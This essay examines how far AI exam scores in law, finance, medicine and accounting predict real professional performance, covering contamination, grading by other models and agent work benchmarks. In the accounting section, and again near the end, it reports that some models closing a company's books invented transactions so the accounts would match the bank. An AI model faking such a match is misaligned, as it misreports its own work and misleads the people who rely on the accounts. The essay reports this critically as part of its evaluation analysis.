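Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and thought it conservative. They said they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point justifies the choice of February. Lower essay scores would reduce the total, but its percentile would still depend on who else is in the group. The July chart also predates the pandemic, and the estimate for first-time candidates, which uses an average published in 2022, was even lower. The main text of their final version gives the total of 297 without a percentile.

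Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. First-time candidates seem the better choice. Martínez himself notes that candidates have little professional reason to score far above the pass mark. A percentile among those who passed is therefore a weak ranking of lawyers.

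University news pages then mixed different measures. According to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, GPT-4 scored 75 percent on the bar exam, compared with an average of 68 percent, and placed in the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School published nearly the same sentence but put the model in the top 15 percent. The 75 and 68 percent figures are shares of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, which leave out half the exam, while the 90th percentile in the draft footnote was for the combined score.

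### Mock exams and pass marks nobody publishes

Bar pass marks are public, but the CFA Institute does not publish the minimum passing score for its finance exams, so researchers who test models on them have to estimate it. For example, GPT-4's narrow fail at Level III holds only if the pass mark that Patel and colleagues used is about right. The minimum score they required in each topic is also an estimate.

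Mock papers add to the uncertainty. Examiners can lower the pass mark when a live paper is unusually hard, but a researcher who applies a fixed pass mark to a mock paper doesn't adjust for its difficulty. Researchers also can't convert the model's score to a percentile unless people have sat the same mock under exam conditions. A mock score well above the pass mark is good evidence that a model would pass the real exam, but the evidence is much weaker when the margin is only a point or two.

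### Marking by another language model

Written answers are expensive to mark, so many researchers have a language model do it, using the marking criteria and often a correct solution. Karp and colleagues were unusually well placed to check this method, because the official committee for the Polish exam marked the three models' written judgments. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same judgments, along with the correct legal analysis and criteria drawn from the committee's documents. To pass, candidates need at least 50 points out of 100 and must not make any fundamental errors.

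| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

All three would have passed comfortably with GPT-4o as examiner, but the committee would have disqualified them for fundamental errors whatever their marks. The committee said Bielik's judgment lacked a complete header and any real legal interpretation, yet GPT-4o gave it only 5 points fewer than the best judgment.

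Most of the gap between the committee's scores and GPT-4o's comes from the substance. The committee gave every model 0 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave every model 28. Their scores for language and style, worth 10 points, never differed by more than 5. GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote fluent judgments that looked like real rulings, which at first fooled even the committee members. They changed their minds once they checked the citations and followed the reasoning.

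Three judgments and one automatic grader are too few to show how often this happens. On the CFA essays, the human grader and the model agreed much more closely, and the human gave higher marks. A finance question with a short answer and a detailed marking scheme leaves a grader less to work out than a legal judgment does. A sensible precaution is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers and publish both sets of marks. Comparing averages wouldn't be enough, because a grader can be right on average and still rank the candidates wrongly.

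### Questions the model has already seen

Even a correctly marked exam can mislead if the model learned the answers in advance. This can happen when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. It doesn't require dishonesty, because past papers, answer keys and forum discussions are common on the web, and developers collect enormous numbers of web pages. Training makes the model more likely to continue a question with the answer that followed it in the text, whether or not it could have worked the answer out.

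Suppose a model can answer 60% of an exam's questions unaided and has also memorised the answers to 30% of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It gets that 30% right, plus 60% of the other 70%, so it scores 72%. If the pass mark is 70%, it passes, but it would fail an equally hard exam made up of new questions, where it would score about 60%. Human candidates study past exams too, but they normally face new questions when they sit the real one.

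A developer can search the training data for the test questions. Katz and colleagues had OpenAI do this for the bar exam, and OpenAI reported that none of their questions were in the data. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its method was to take three random 50-character strings from each question and look for exact matches. A match shows that the string was in the data, but the question itself may not have been, since the string might come from a widely quoted statute. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the search would miss a paraphrase or translation of the question. Outsiders usually can't repeat the search because they don't have the data.

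Researchers can instead reword the questions, changing the names, numbers and phrasing while keeping the legal or medical point. Some also change the answer options, mainly to probe reasoning. If the score drops sharply, the model may have relied on the original wording. It may also be bad at reading unfamiliar phrasing, or the new version may be harder, so it helps to try both versions on people. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has learned a worked solution may recognise the same problem in different words.

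Questions written after the training data ends give the cleanest test, since the model can't have memorised them. Candidates sat the bar exam's written half in July 2022, and most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The multiple-choice half used older questions, so ruling out memorisation there depended on OpenAI's search of the training data. GPT-4's much better performance on that half is poor evidence of contamination, because writing an essay is a different task from picking an option.

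In March 2023, within a week of GPT-4's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case against its exam results. They tested the model on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. They concluded that it had memorised solutions, and they doubted that OpenAI's search for matching strings would catch every such case in the professional exams. They could not run the same test on those exams because they had no clean way to sort the questions by date. They considered contamination the smaller problem. Professional exams test knowledge more than the practical skills of the job, they argued, so even an uncontaminated score would be weak evidence of how a model would do as a lawyer.

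Newer exams address the memorisation part of this argument. The Maryland finals on which o3 earned its A+s in spring 2025 are one example, if the professors wrote new papers that semester, as is usual. The 2025 Polish exam is a better one, because Karp and colleagues sat it without knowing the questions and had also tested the same models on 249 questions from earlier years. Without documents to consult, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9% on the old questions and 72.0% on the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 69.5% to 64.0%, and Bielik from 65.9% to 64.0%. Guessing would give about a third, so the models' scores clearly reflect a good deal of procurement law beyond memorised exam answers.

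The small declines may reflect some contamination of the old papers. But 6 points on a 50-question test is three questions, and the examining committee told the researchers that the papers also differed in difficulty. GPT-4.1's score fell further, from 88.4% on the old questions to 74.0% on the new, when it used the researchers' most elaborate system for searching statutes and rulings. The researchers had tuned that system on the old papers and picked it because it did best on them, which can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the questions.

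## Whether a pass means for a model what it means for a person

Even a well-run test on new questions only shows how a model answers exam questions. A hospital that hires a doctor who passed also assumes she can do many things the exam didn't test, which is usually a safe assumption about a person. A model's score can be just as accurate without justifying that assumption.

### Why exams work for people

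Spain's exam for entry to medical specialty training, the MIR, has about 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A right answer adds three points and a wrong one subtracts one, so blind guessing scores zero on average. According to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, 13,711 people sat the exam in January 2025 and competed for 9,007 training places. The exam makes up 90% of the grade used to rank them, and their academic record makes up 10%.

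A written medical exam doesn't require candidates to feel an abdomen, calm a frightened patient or notice that a colleague has drawn up the wrong dose. It is still useful because people who have the knowledge it tests tend to have these abilities too. Candidates learned their medicine at medical schools, which also taught them to examine patients. A student who can answer ten questions about heart failure has usually met patients with the condition. Examiners also don't check whether candidates can remember a conversation from that morning, because practically all of them can.

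A language model learned its medicine mostly from text, so it may have the knowledge without the abilities that accompany it in a doctor. Doctors usually reach a diagnosis by narrowing down a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, a process called differential diagnosis. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues found that models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible conditions, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

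### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning behind using a test into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework, advises researchers to collect evidence on the most questionable assumption in these inferences.

Scoring a multiple-choice exam against an official key works as well for a model as for a person.

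Generalization is the inference from that score to how the candidate would do on other questions of the same kind. The MIR supports this inference well for people. *The MIR 2018 Exam* analysed the answers of 3,868 physicians and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.944. This statistic approaches 1 when candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the rest. A model's score may generalize less well, because it can change with the prompt or from one run to the next, and because the model may have seen the questions in training.

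Extrapolation from the exam to real life is the most doubtful of the four inferences for a model. It depends on tested and untested abilities occurring together, and everything examiners know about that is based on people. A model that improves from 90% to 99% has shown that it knows more of what the exam covers, but the link between that knowledge and the rest of the job is as uncertain as before.

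How much an exam result justifies depends on the decision it is used to make. A good MIR score admits a doctor to four or five years of specialist training in a hospital, where senior colleagues can catch her mistakes. The same score would be much weaker grounds for letting her, or a model, treat patients alone.

### Which questions people and models find hard

If a model were like a very strong human candidate, it should make most of its mistakes on the questions that people find hard. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested this on the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, which have 839 valid questions in total. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). They tested each version with a neutral prompt and with one that told it to answer as an expert,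 which makes 12 configurations.

The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 questions correctly, or 94.8%. It missed only one of the 203 medical questions but about one in ten of the nursing questions. The weakest, Haiku with the neutral prompt, got 85.2%. The average candidate scored 65.3% in medicine, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing, with blanks counted as wrong.

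For 828 of the questions, the researchers could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. They ranked the questions by each share, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models found the same questions hard, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

That figure is hard to interpret alone, because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly. This lowers the correlation by ranking those questions as equally easy for the models, however much their difficulty varies for people. The researchers therefore simulated the results they would have seen if the models differed from human candidates only in being better.

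The simulation assumes that each question has a single difficulty, the same for people and models, and that the models' advantage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number on every question. Suppose that number is 20. If half the candidates get a question right, their odds are 1 to 1, so the models' odds are 20 to 1, a 95% chance. If 20% of candidates get it right, odds of 1 to 4 become 20 to 4, or 83%. If 80% do, odds of 4 to 1 become 80 to 1, or 99%. The models would make few mistakes, mostly on questions that candidates also tend to get wrong.

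The researchers chose the advantage that reproduced the models' actual average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of the runs between 0.59 and 0.66, and no run came as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that fewer than half the candidates would get right but all 12 configurations would, while the actual number was 147.

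This is decent evidence that difficulty is partly different for models, but the gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may exaggerate the difference. Simulations of this type normally treat every answer as independent, whereas these 12 configurations come from only four models. They are more like four students who sit the exam 12 times between them. A student who had never learned about a certain drug would miss the question about it every time. Repeated misses like this would lower the correlation, and repeated successes would add to the hard questions that all 12 get right, even if the four were ordinary top students. The correlation was also 0.40 for a smaller panel of the three Claude models and one version of GPT-5.2, but the 0.63 prediction applies only to the full panel.

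The assumption that models have an equal advantage everywhere could also be wrong. They might have an enormous advantage on rare drugs and a small one on everyday nursing, and a single difficulty scale could still describe the questions reasonably well. The researchers accept this, and claim only that the data don't fit the simulation they specified, not that they have found a separate kind of ability.

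Although the models found somewhat different questions hard than candidates did, their mistakes looked fairly similar to candidates' mistakes. Configurations chose a wrong option 672 times, and 63.7% of those choices were the wrong option most popular with candidates. If the models had picked among the wrong options in the same proportions as candidates did, the figure would have been 64.9%.

The researchers also checked whether crude cues could explain the high scores. Always choosing the longest option gets 34.6% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. That is a flaw in the exams, but it is far too small to explain a score of 94.8%, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the models relied on such cues.

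Questions with images were harder for the models. In medicine, the researchers supplied the pictures, and the configurations answered 89.9% of the image questions correctly, compared with 96.6% of the others. In nursing and pharmacy, the researchers sent only the text, and the configurations answered 71.2% of the image questions correctly, compared with 95.1% of the others. A person who got seven out of ten image questions right would seem to be good at reading images, but these models did it without seeing any. They must have used the text, the answer options or something they remembered. Comparing medicine with nursing and pharmacy can't show how much the pictures help, because the exams differ and each group had only 24 image questions.

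The study has other limits, most of which the researchers list. They ran each configuration once, on one year's exams in one format, and did not test for contamination. They had totals for the human candidates but no individual results, so they couldn't formally test whether the exams measure the same thing in people and models. Healthcademia, the company that funded the study, sells a medical chatbot, which the researchers tested but kept out of the main comparison. They also had no data on clinical work by either the models or the candidates.

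### Changing the question but not the medicine

Another way to find out what a score depends on is to alter a question without changing the medical knowledge it needs. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. All six models then answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

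| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the table in the article. The article's text matches three of the drops to different models, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The other three models have the same drops in both. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* follows the table, while PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* follows the text.

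Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed, so a drop suggests pattern matching. This goes too far, because the altered version requires a model to be confident that each of the three remaining options is wrong, rather than just find the best of four. Small error rates add up here as they did on Japan's bar exam, so a model that is right about each option 95% of the time would reject all three only 86% of the time. Medical questions also often ask for the most appropriate next step, and the second-best step can look acceptable once the best is removed. No physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

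A drop of nearly 40 points is still hard to explain this way. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got more than 80% of the original questions right but fewer than half of the altered ones. They were probably recognising familiar answers much of the time. If so, their exam scores are a poor guide to how they would handle a patient whose condition isn't on the list.

Models from 2026 do better on the same benchmark. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and added one stating that none of the others was correct. Accuracy fell from 92% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 96% to 89% for Grok 4.3, from 94% to 88% for GPT-5.5 and from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The differences between the models are too small to rank them. The prompt warned that the right answer might be missing, which made the task easier. When the same change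 was made to questions from MedMCQA, another medical benchmark, the models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, although they would have missed some of those questions anyway.

Models do worse when they have to answer without reasoning first. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same substitution in 2,382 questions, and 21 of the 23 model configurations they tested lost accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fell from 78.6% to 68.4%, Google's Gemma 4 31B from 82.3% to 65.9%, and Baichuan-M3, a medical model, from 72.1% to 51.1%.

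Even the newest models can fail to notice when a difficult question has no correct answer among its options. Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options for 18 rheumatology cases that did not include the correct diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 cases, and GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, chose it in none. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers of the models tested, but still answered 54% of the questions in a hard medical set after the researchers removed the right answer.

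*ROUNDS* (2026) removed the answer options entirely and asked seven models to name the diagnosis. Their average accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.0%. On one set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without them. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, so the drop alone doesn't show that models differ from people. But the lower figure is the better guide to how a model would do with patients, because they don't come with a list of options.

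In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), 28 models answered questions about whether a drug was safe for a patient. They averaged 63.6% on questions that followed the guidelines directly and 45.1% on counterfactual ones, which change a detail about the patient. All 28 did worse on the counterfactual questions. They had particular trouble when the new detail meant that a warning no longer applied, and tended to keep the warning anyway. This is the most worrying of the altered-question results, because judging whether a drug is safe for a patient requires noticing such details.

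### How much the replies explain

Defenders of the exam results can point out that exams are imperfect guides to people too. A candidate with an excellent score may become a mediocre doctor, and the link between licensing scores and later practice may be only modest. The MIR's high alpha shows that the questions rank candidates consistently, but it does not measure whether the top candidates treat patients better. The data from Spain cannot settle this either, because they end on exam day.

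If the link is modest, that is a good reason to trust all exam scores less, but it doesn't make a model's score more informative. Health authorities can accept a modest link because the exam is only one of their checks. The candidates who passed and those who narrowly failed all have medical degrees, and those who get a place still have years of training ahead. A model that has only an exam score lacks these other checks.

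The data better support the reply that different errors need not mean lower ability. On 147 of the Spanish questions, the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. On average, 24.4% of candidates got these questions right, compared with 79.5% of the configurations. There was also no question that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong, although the simulation predicts this too because the models made so few mistakes. On this evidence, the models know more examinable medicine than most of the people who sat the exams. But the models find different questions difficult, which is a reason to doubt that the usual conclusions about a high scorer apply to them. This difference does not show whether they would be better or worse doctors.

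Newer models also seem less fragile, at least when they reason before answering. On MedQA, the drops shrank from 9–38 points to 2–10 points in about a year, though the hint in the later prompts probably accounts for some of that. In the earlier test, the two reasoning models had the smallest drops. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a study of Japan's medical licensing exam, found the same trend with ordinary questions. GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95%, and images and harder questions lowered their scores much less than they lowered earlier models' scores. Some of their remaining errors would be odd for a doctor, such as confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans.

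Better robustness strengthens generalization, because a model that copes with altered questions is likely to cope with next year's exam. It does less for extrapolation. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that a benchmark can establish a capability only within a nomological network, a theory of how that capability relates to others and to things people can observe. Medical schools and hospitals could learn from generations of doctors which abilities go together, but researchers have to find this out for models by giving them the work itself.

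## How exam-passing models do on professional work

Since 2025, several groups have given language models assignments from real jobs and judged the finished work. In most of these tests the model runs as an agent, with software that lets it open files, run code and use other programs until it reports that the job is done. In October 2025, the top scores on two of these tests were 47.6% and 2.5%, so work scores need as much explanation as exam scores.

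### Work products compared with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must return a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

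For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with a professional's. They weren't told which was which but could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. The experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and GPT-4o, which had passed the first two CFA levels the year before, had 12.5%. OpenAI has since reported win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These are OpenAI's scores for its own models on its own benchmark, but that doesn't explain so large a rise.

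When additional experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of the ratings they preferred the model's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

Winning doesn't mean that the model could hold the job, either. The prompt supplies the full context, and the model gets one attempt and never talks to anyone. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on private data, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of healthcare and finance work, reports that expert graders rated 89% of these 220 tasks as well specified, but managers' instructions are rarely that clear.

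### Complete freelance projects

The score of 2.5% comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The model receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project, such as a floor plan, a small game or an animated video. Judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

A panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the projects from Manus, the best agent, and 0.8% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). About half the projects failed because the work was poor and about a third because the agent never finished, according to The Daily Beast's *Study Reveals AI Probably Can't Do Your Job*. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists corrupt files, empty deliverables and truncated videos among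 the failures, and compares another common problem to a set of house plans whose 3D image shows a different house.

These scores and the first GDPval scores appeared within weeks of each other, so the gap comes from differences in the projects, not from progress between the two tests. A freelance job can take days, and many of these involved design, video or 3D work, where a model has to check its own output visually for mistakes. GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets, which models handle well. The standards also differ, because in GDPval a model only has to match a professional's work, which may be mediocre. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and describes agents several generations behind the current ones, so it is a poor guide to what a client would get today.

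### The Berkeley study

In July 2026 newspapers and websites, including The College Fix in *‘Far from human level’* (2026), reported that leading models had scored below 25% on job tasks in a study from the University of California, Berkeley. Yiyou Sun, a lead researcher on the study, told FrontierNews.ai that his group wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

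The figure comes from Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the researchers publish only about a tenth to keep the rest out of training data. One task is to cut a running cheetah out of one video and place it convincingly in another.

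The agent gets a written description of the task and a remote computer with the input files and the software a professional would use. It has up to five hours to save its work in an output folder. A program then compares the work with the professional's, which the agent cannot see. In many tasks, the work must meet a condition to earn any credit. For example, a path for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however well the path follows the shape.

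OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did best, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It earned full marks on 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier and on none of the 38 in the hardest. A few other agents solved one of those 38. With partial credit, Codex averaged 64.7% in the easiest tier, so it often did most of a job but got something wrong.

The results table also has no human score to compare with the "below 25%" figure, and nobody knows how many professionals would earn full marks on someone else's project in five hours. The time limit mattered little for the agents, because only 3.8% of runs hit it.

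Agents have improved quickly since. Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark, keeps the leaderboards. On its *Agents' Last Exam* board, which used 147 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. Snorkel AI then replaced that board with *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks, and by November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 45.9%. Part of that rise comes from the new selection of tasks, since Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% and Astra 42.6% on the new board, though neither model had changed. The fairest comparison with June's 24.0% is therefore the 38.2%, still a large gain within months.

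Models score much lower on narrower tests of finance and law work than on the exams. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored up to 97.6% on the mock CFA Level I, but the best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists for MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, is 15.8%. The best score it lists for legal workflows is 46.0%. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks, and the best of eight agents completed 24.0% on its first try.

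### Accounting

Researchers have tested AI models on both accounting exams and everyday accounting work. In 2023, Marc Eulerich, David Wood and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass the main American accounting certification exams, including the one for certified public accountants (CPAs). It averaged 85.1% with worked examples and access to tools such as a calculator. But the leading models in Hong and colleagues' tests failed the Korean equivalent.

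Much of an accountant's routine work goes into the month-end close, which involves checking the ledger against the bank statements, assigning income and costs to the right month, and tracking down whatever doesn't match. A mistake in one month can make later months wrong too. If a company pays $12,000 in January for a year of software and the bookkeeper records it all as a January cost, January's costs will be $11,000 too high and those of each of the next 11 months will be $1,000 too low.

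In 2025 the software company Penrose tested AI models by having them close a real company's books month after month. The best were about 95% accurate in the early months, but their errors built up, and by the end of the year their balances were off by around 15%. Some models invented transactions to make the accounts agree with the bank. An exam could hardly have revealed how errors build up, because candidates don't have to base each answer on their previous one.

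In July 2026, a larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, each with its own accounting system and files. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of marking criteria for each. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Given eight tries at each task, no model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks even once, or more than 2.6% every time. Consistency matters to a company that has to close its books every month, and even a model with a 90% chance of success per attempt would have only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

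Three months later, Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reported that models had averaged 100% and accountants 37%, and quoted Elon Musk as saying that AI "is now acing accounting exams". The figures come from Barton's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (2026), which did not involve an exam. Barton works for Mercor, the company behind the two APEX benchmarks. He hired 12 licensed CPAs with an average of five and a half years' experience and gave them simplified versions of four month-end tasks from *APEX-Accounting*. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table.

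The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and never needed ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each marking criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. (Asianet Newsable gives these as the costs of a whole task.)

The claim is true of these four tasks, but it doesn't mean the average accountant gets 63% of the job wrong. The tasks were originally written to stump models and had many small requirements that built on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants tested also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Barton says that the tasks turned out to reward what models do best, such as searching files and following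 detailed instructions, and that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable.

The result is still striking. Barton had planned to measure how much a model helps an accountant, but gave up because the models' scores were already perfect. GPT-4o had scored near zero on the same tasks, and in spring 2025 o3 became the first model to pass the human average. The low scores of qualified people should also change how to interpret the other benchmarks. If CPAs average 37% on simplified tasks, a model's 24% on a harder test may not be far below what a professional would score under the same rules.

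Two accounting software companies have also tested AI models, with less dramatic results. DualEntry tried 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Digits had models classify 2,000 transactions and found in 2026 that five general-purpose models beat its human baseline for the first time, though its own product beat them all by at least 17 points. Both companies benefit if general models look useful but not quite good enough.

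In practice most firms combine the two. Murray (2025) describes research by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that they finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. This large gain came in 2025 or earlier, when models still made many mistakes on their own.

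### Medicine

AI models were scoring highly on medical exams by 2024, and Andrew Bean and colleagues, in a group led by Oxford University, tested whether the models could help patients. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

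When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. The models' medical knowledge was lost in conversations with people, who named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Users often left out important symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and the models often failed to ask. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but usually alongside others, and the user had to pick. Exam questions avoid these problems because a doctor has already decided which facts to include, and the answer goes straight to the examiner.

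*DAYJOB* traces how medical testing of AI models has moved from licensing questions to conversations that physicians mark against written criteria, simulated consultations, and tasks in electronic health records. These newer tests are closer to practice, but when Bean and colleagues also replaced their human users with simulated ones, the simulation did not predict how badly real people would do. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but exam scores can't show whether they do.

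The results were much better when the user was a clinician. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. In some visits, a tool built on GPT-4o read the clinician's notes in the background and raised a warning when it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the visits with the tool and those without it.

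OpenAI had an interest in that result, and fewer errors on paper do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Still, GPT-4o was of some use in Nairobi, although it was one of the three models that had failed to help the public in the Oxford trial. In Nairobi, a trained clinician had examined the patient and written down the relevant findings, and could ignore a bad warning.

### Why good exam scores don't carry over

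An exam question contains everything a candidate needs, but much of the effort at work goes into finding out which figures to trust or what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Oxford participants were, in effect, writing prompts like these.

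Misunderstanding the job was also the main problem in *Agents' Last Exam*. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters were errors of understanding or approach, such as writing an improvised script where a professional would open specialist software. They attribute these errors to a lack of specialised knowledge. According to the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), Zhenglu Li, who worked on the project, thinks too few people from different disciplines help to train the models.

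GPT-5 and its rivals had their highest win rates on GDPval tasks that take a person under two hours, and the rates fell steadily as tasks grew longer. Measurements of time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, rest on the same pattern. Part of the explanation is that one mistake can spoil a whole job, whereas a wrong exam answer loses only the marks for that question. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and any failure spoils the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

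| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

People can finish long jobs despite making errors because they notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. Suppose the worker in the 95% example catches and repairs half of its errors. Each step then effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is 90%. Recovering from errors therefore matters as much as avoiding them, and an exam with one answer per question barely tests the ability to recover.

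An agent's ability to recover from a mistake depends on there being some sign of it. Code that crashes produces an error message, and a ledger that doesn't match the bank's records is an obvious warning, though some of Penrose's models responded by faking the match. An agent that misreads a brief gets no warning.

The assumption of independent steps is also doubtful. A model that misunderstands the assignment at the start will get many later steps wrong, so its errors may be concentrated in a few runs while it gets nearly every step right in the others. In the extreme case, where every error comes from the same 5% of runs, it would finish 95% of jobs rather than 36%. The Berkeley failures look more like early misunderstandings than accumulated slips, but Penrose's bookkeeping errors did accumulate. The table is a fair warning about long tasks, but it is not a sound way to forecast performance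 on them from an exam score.

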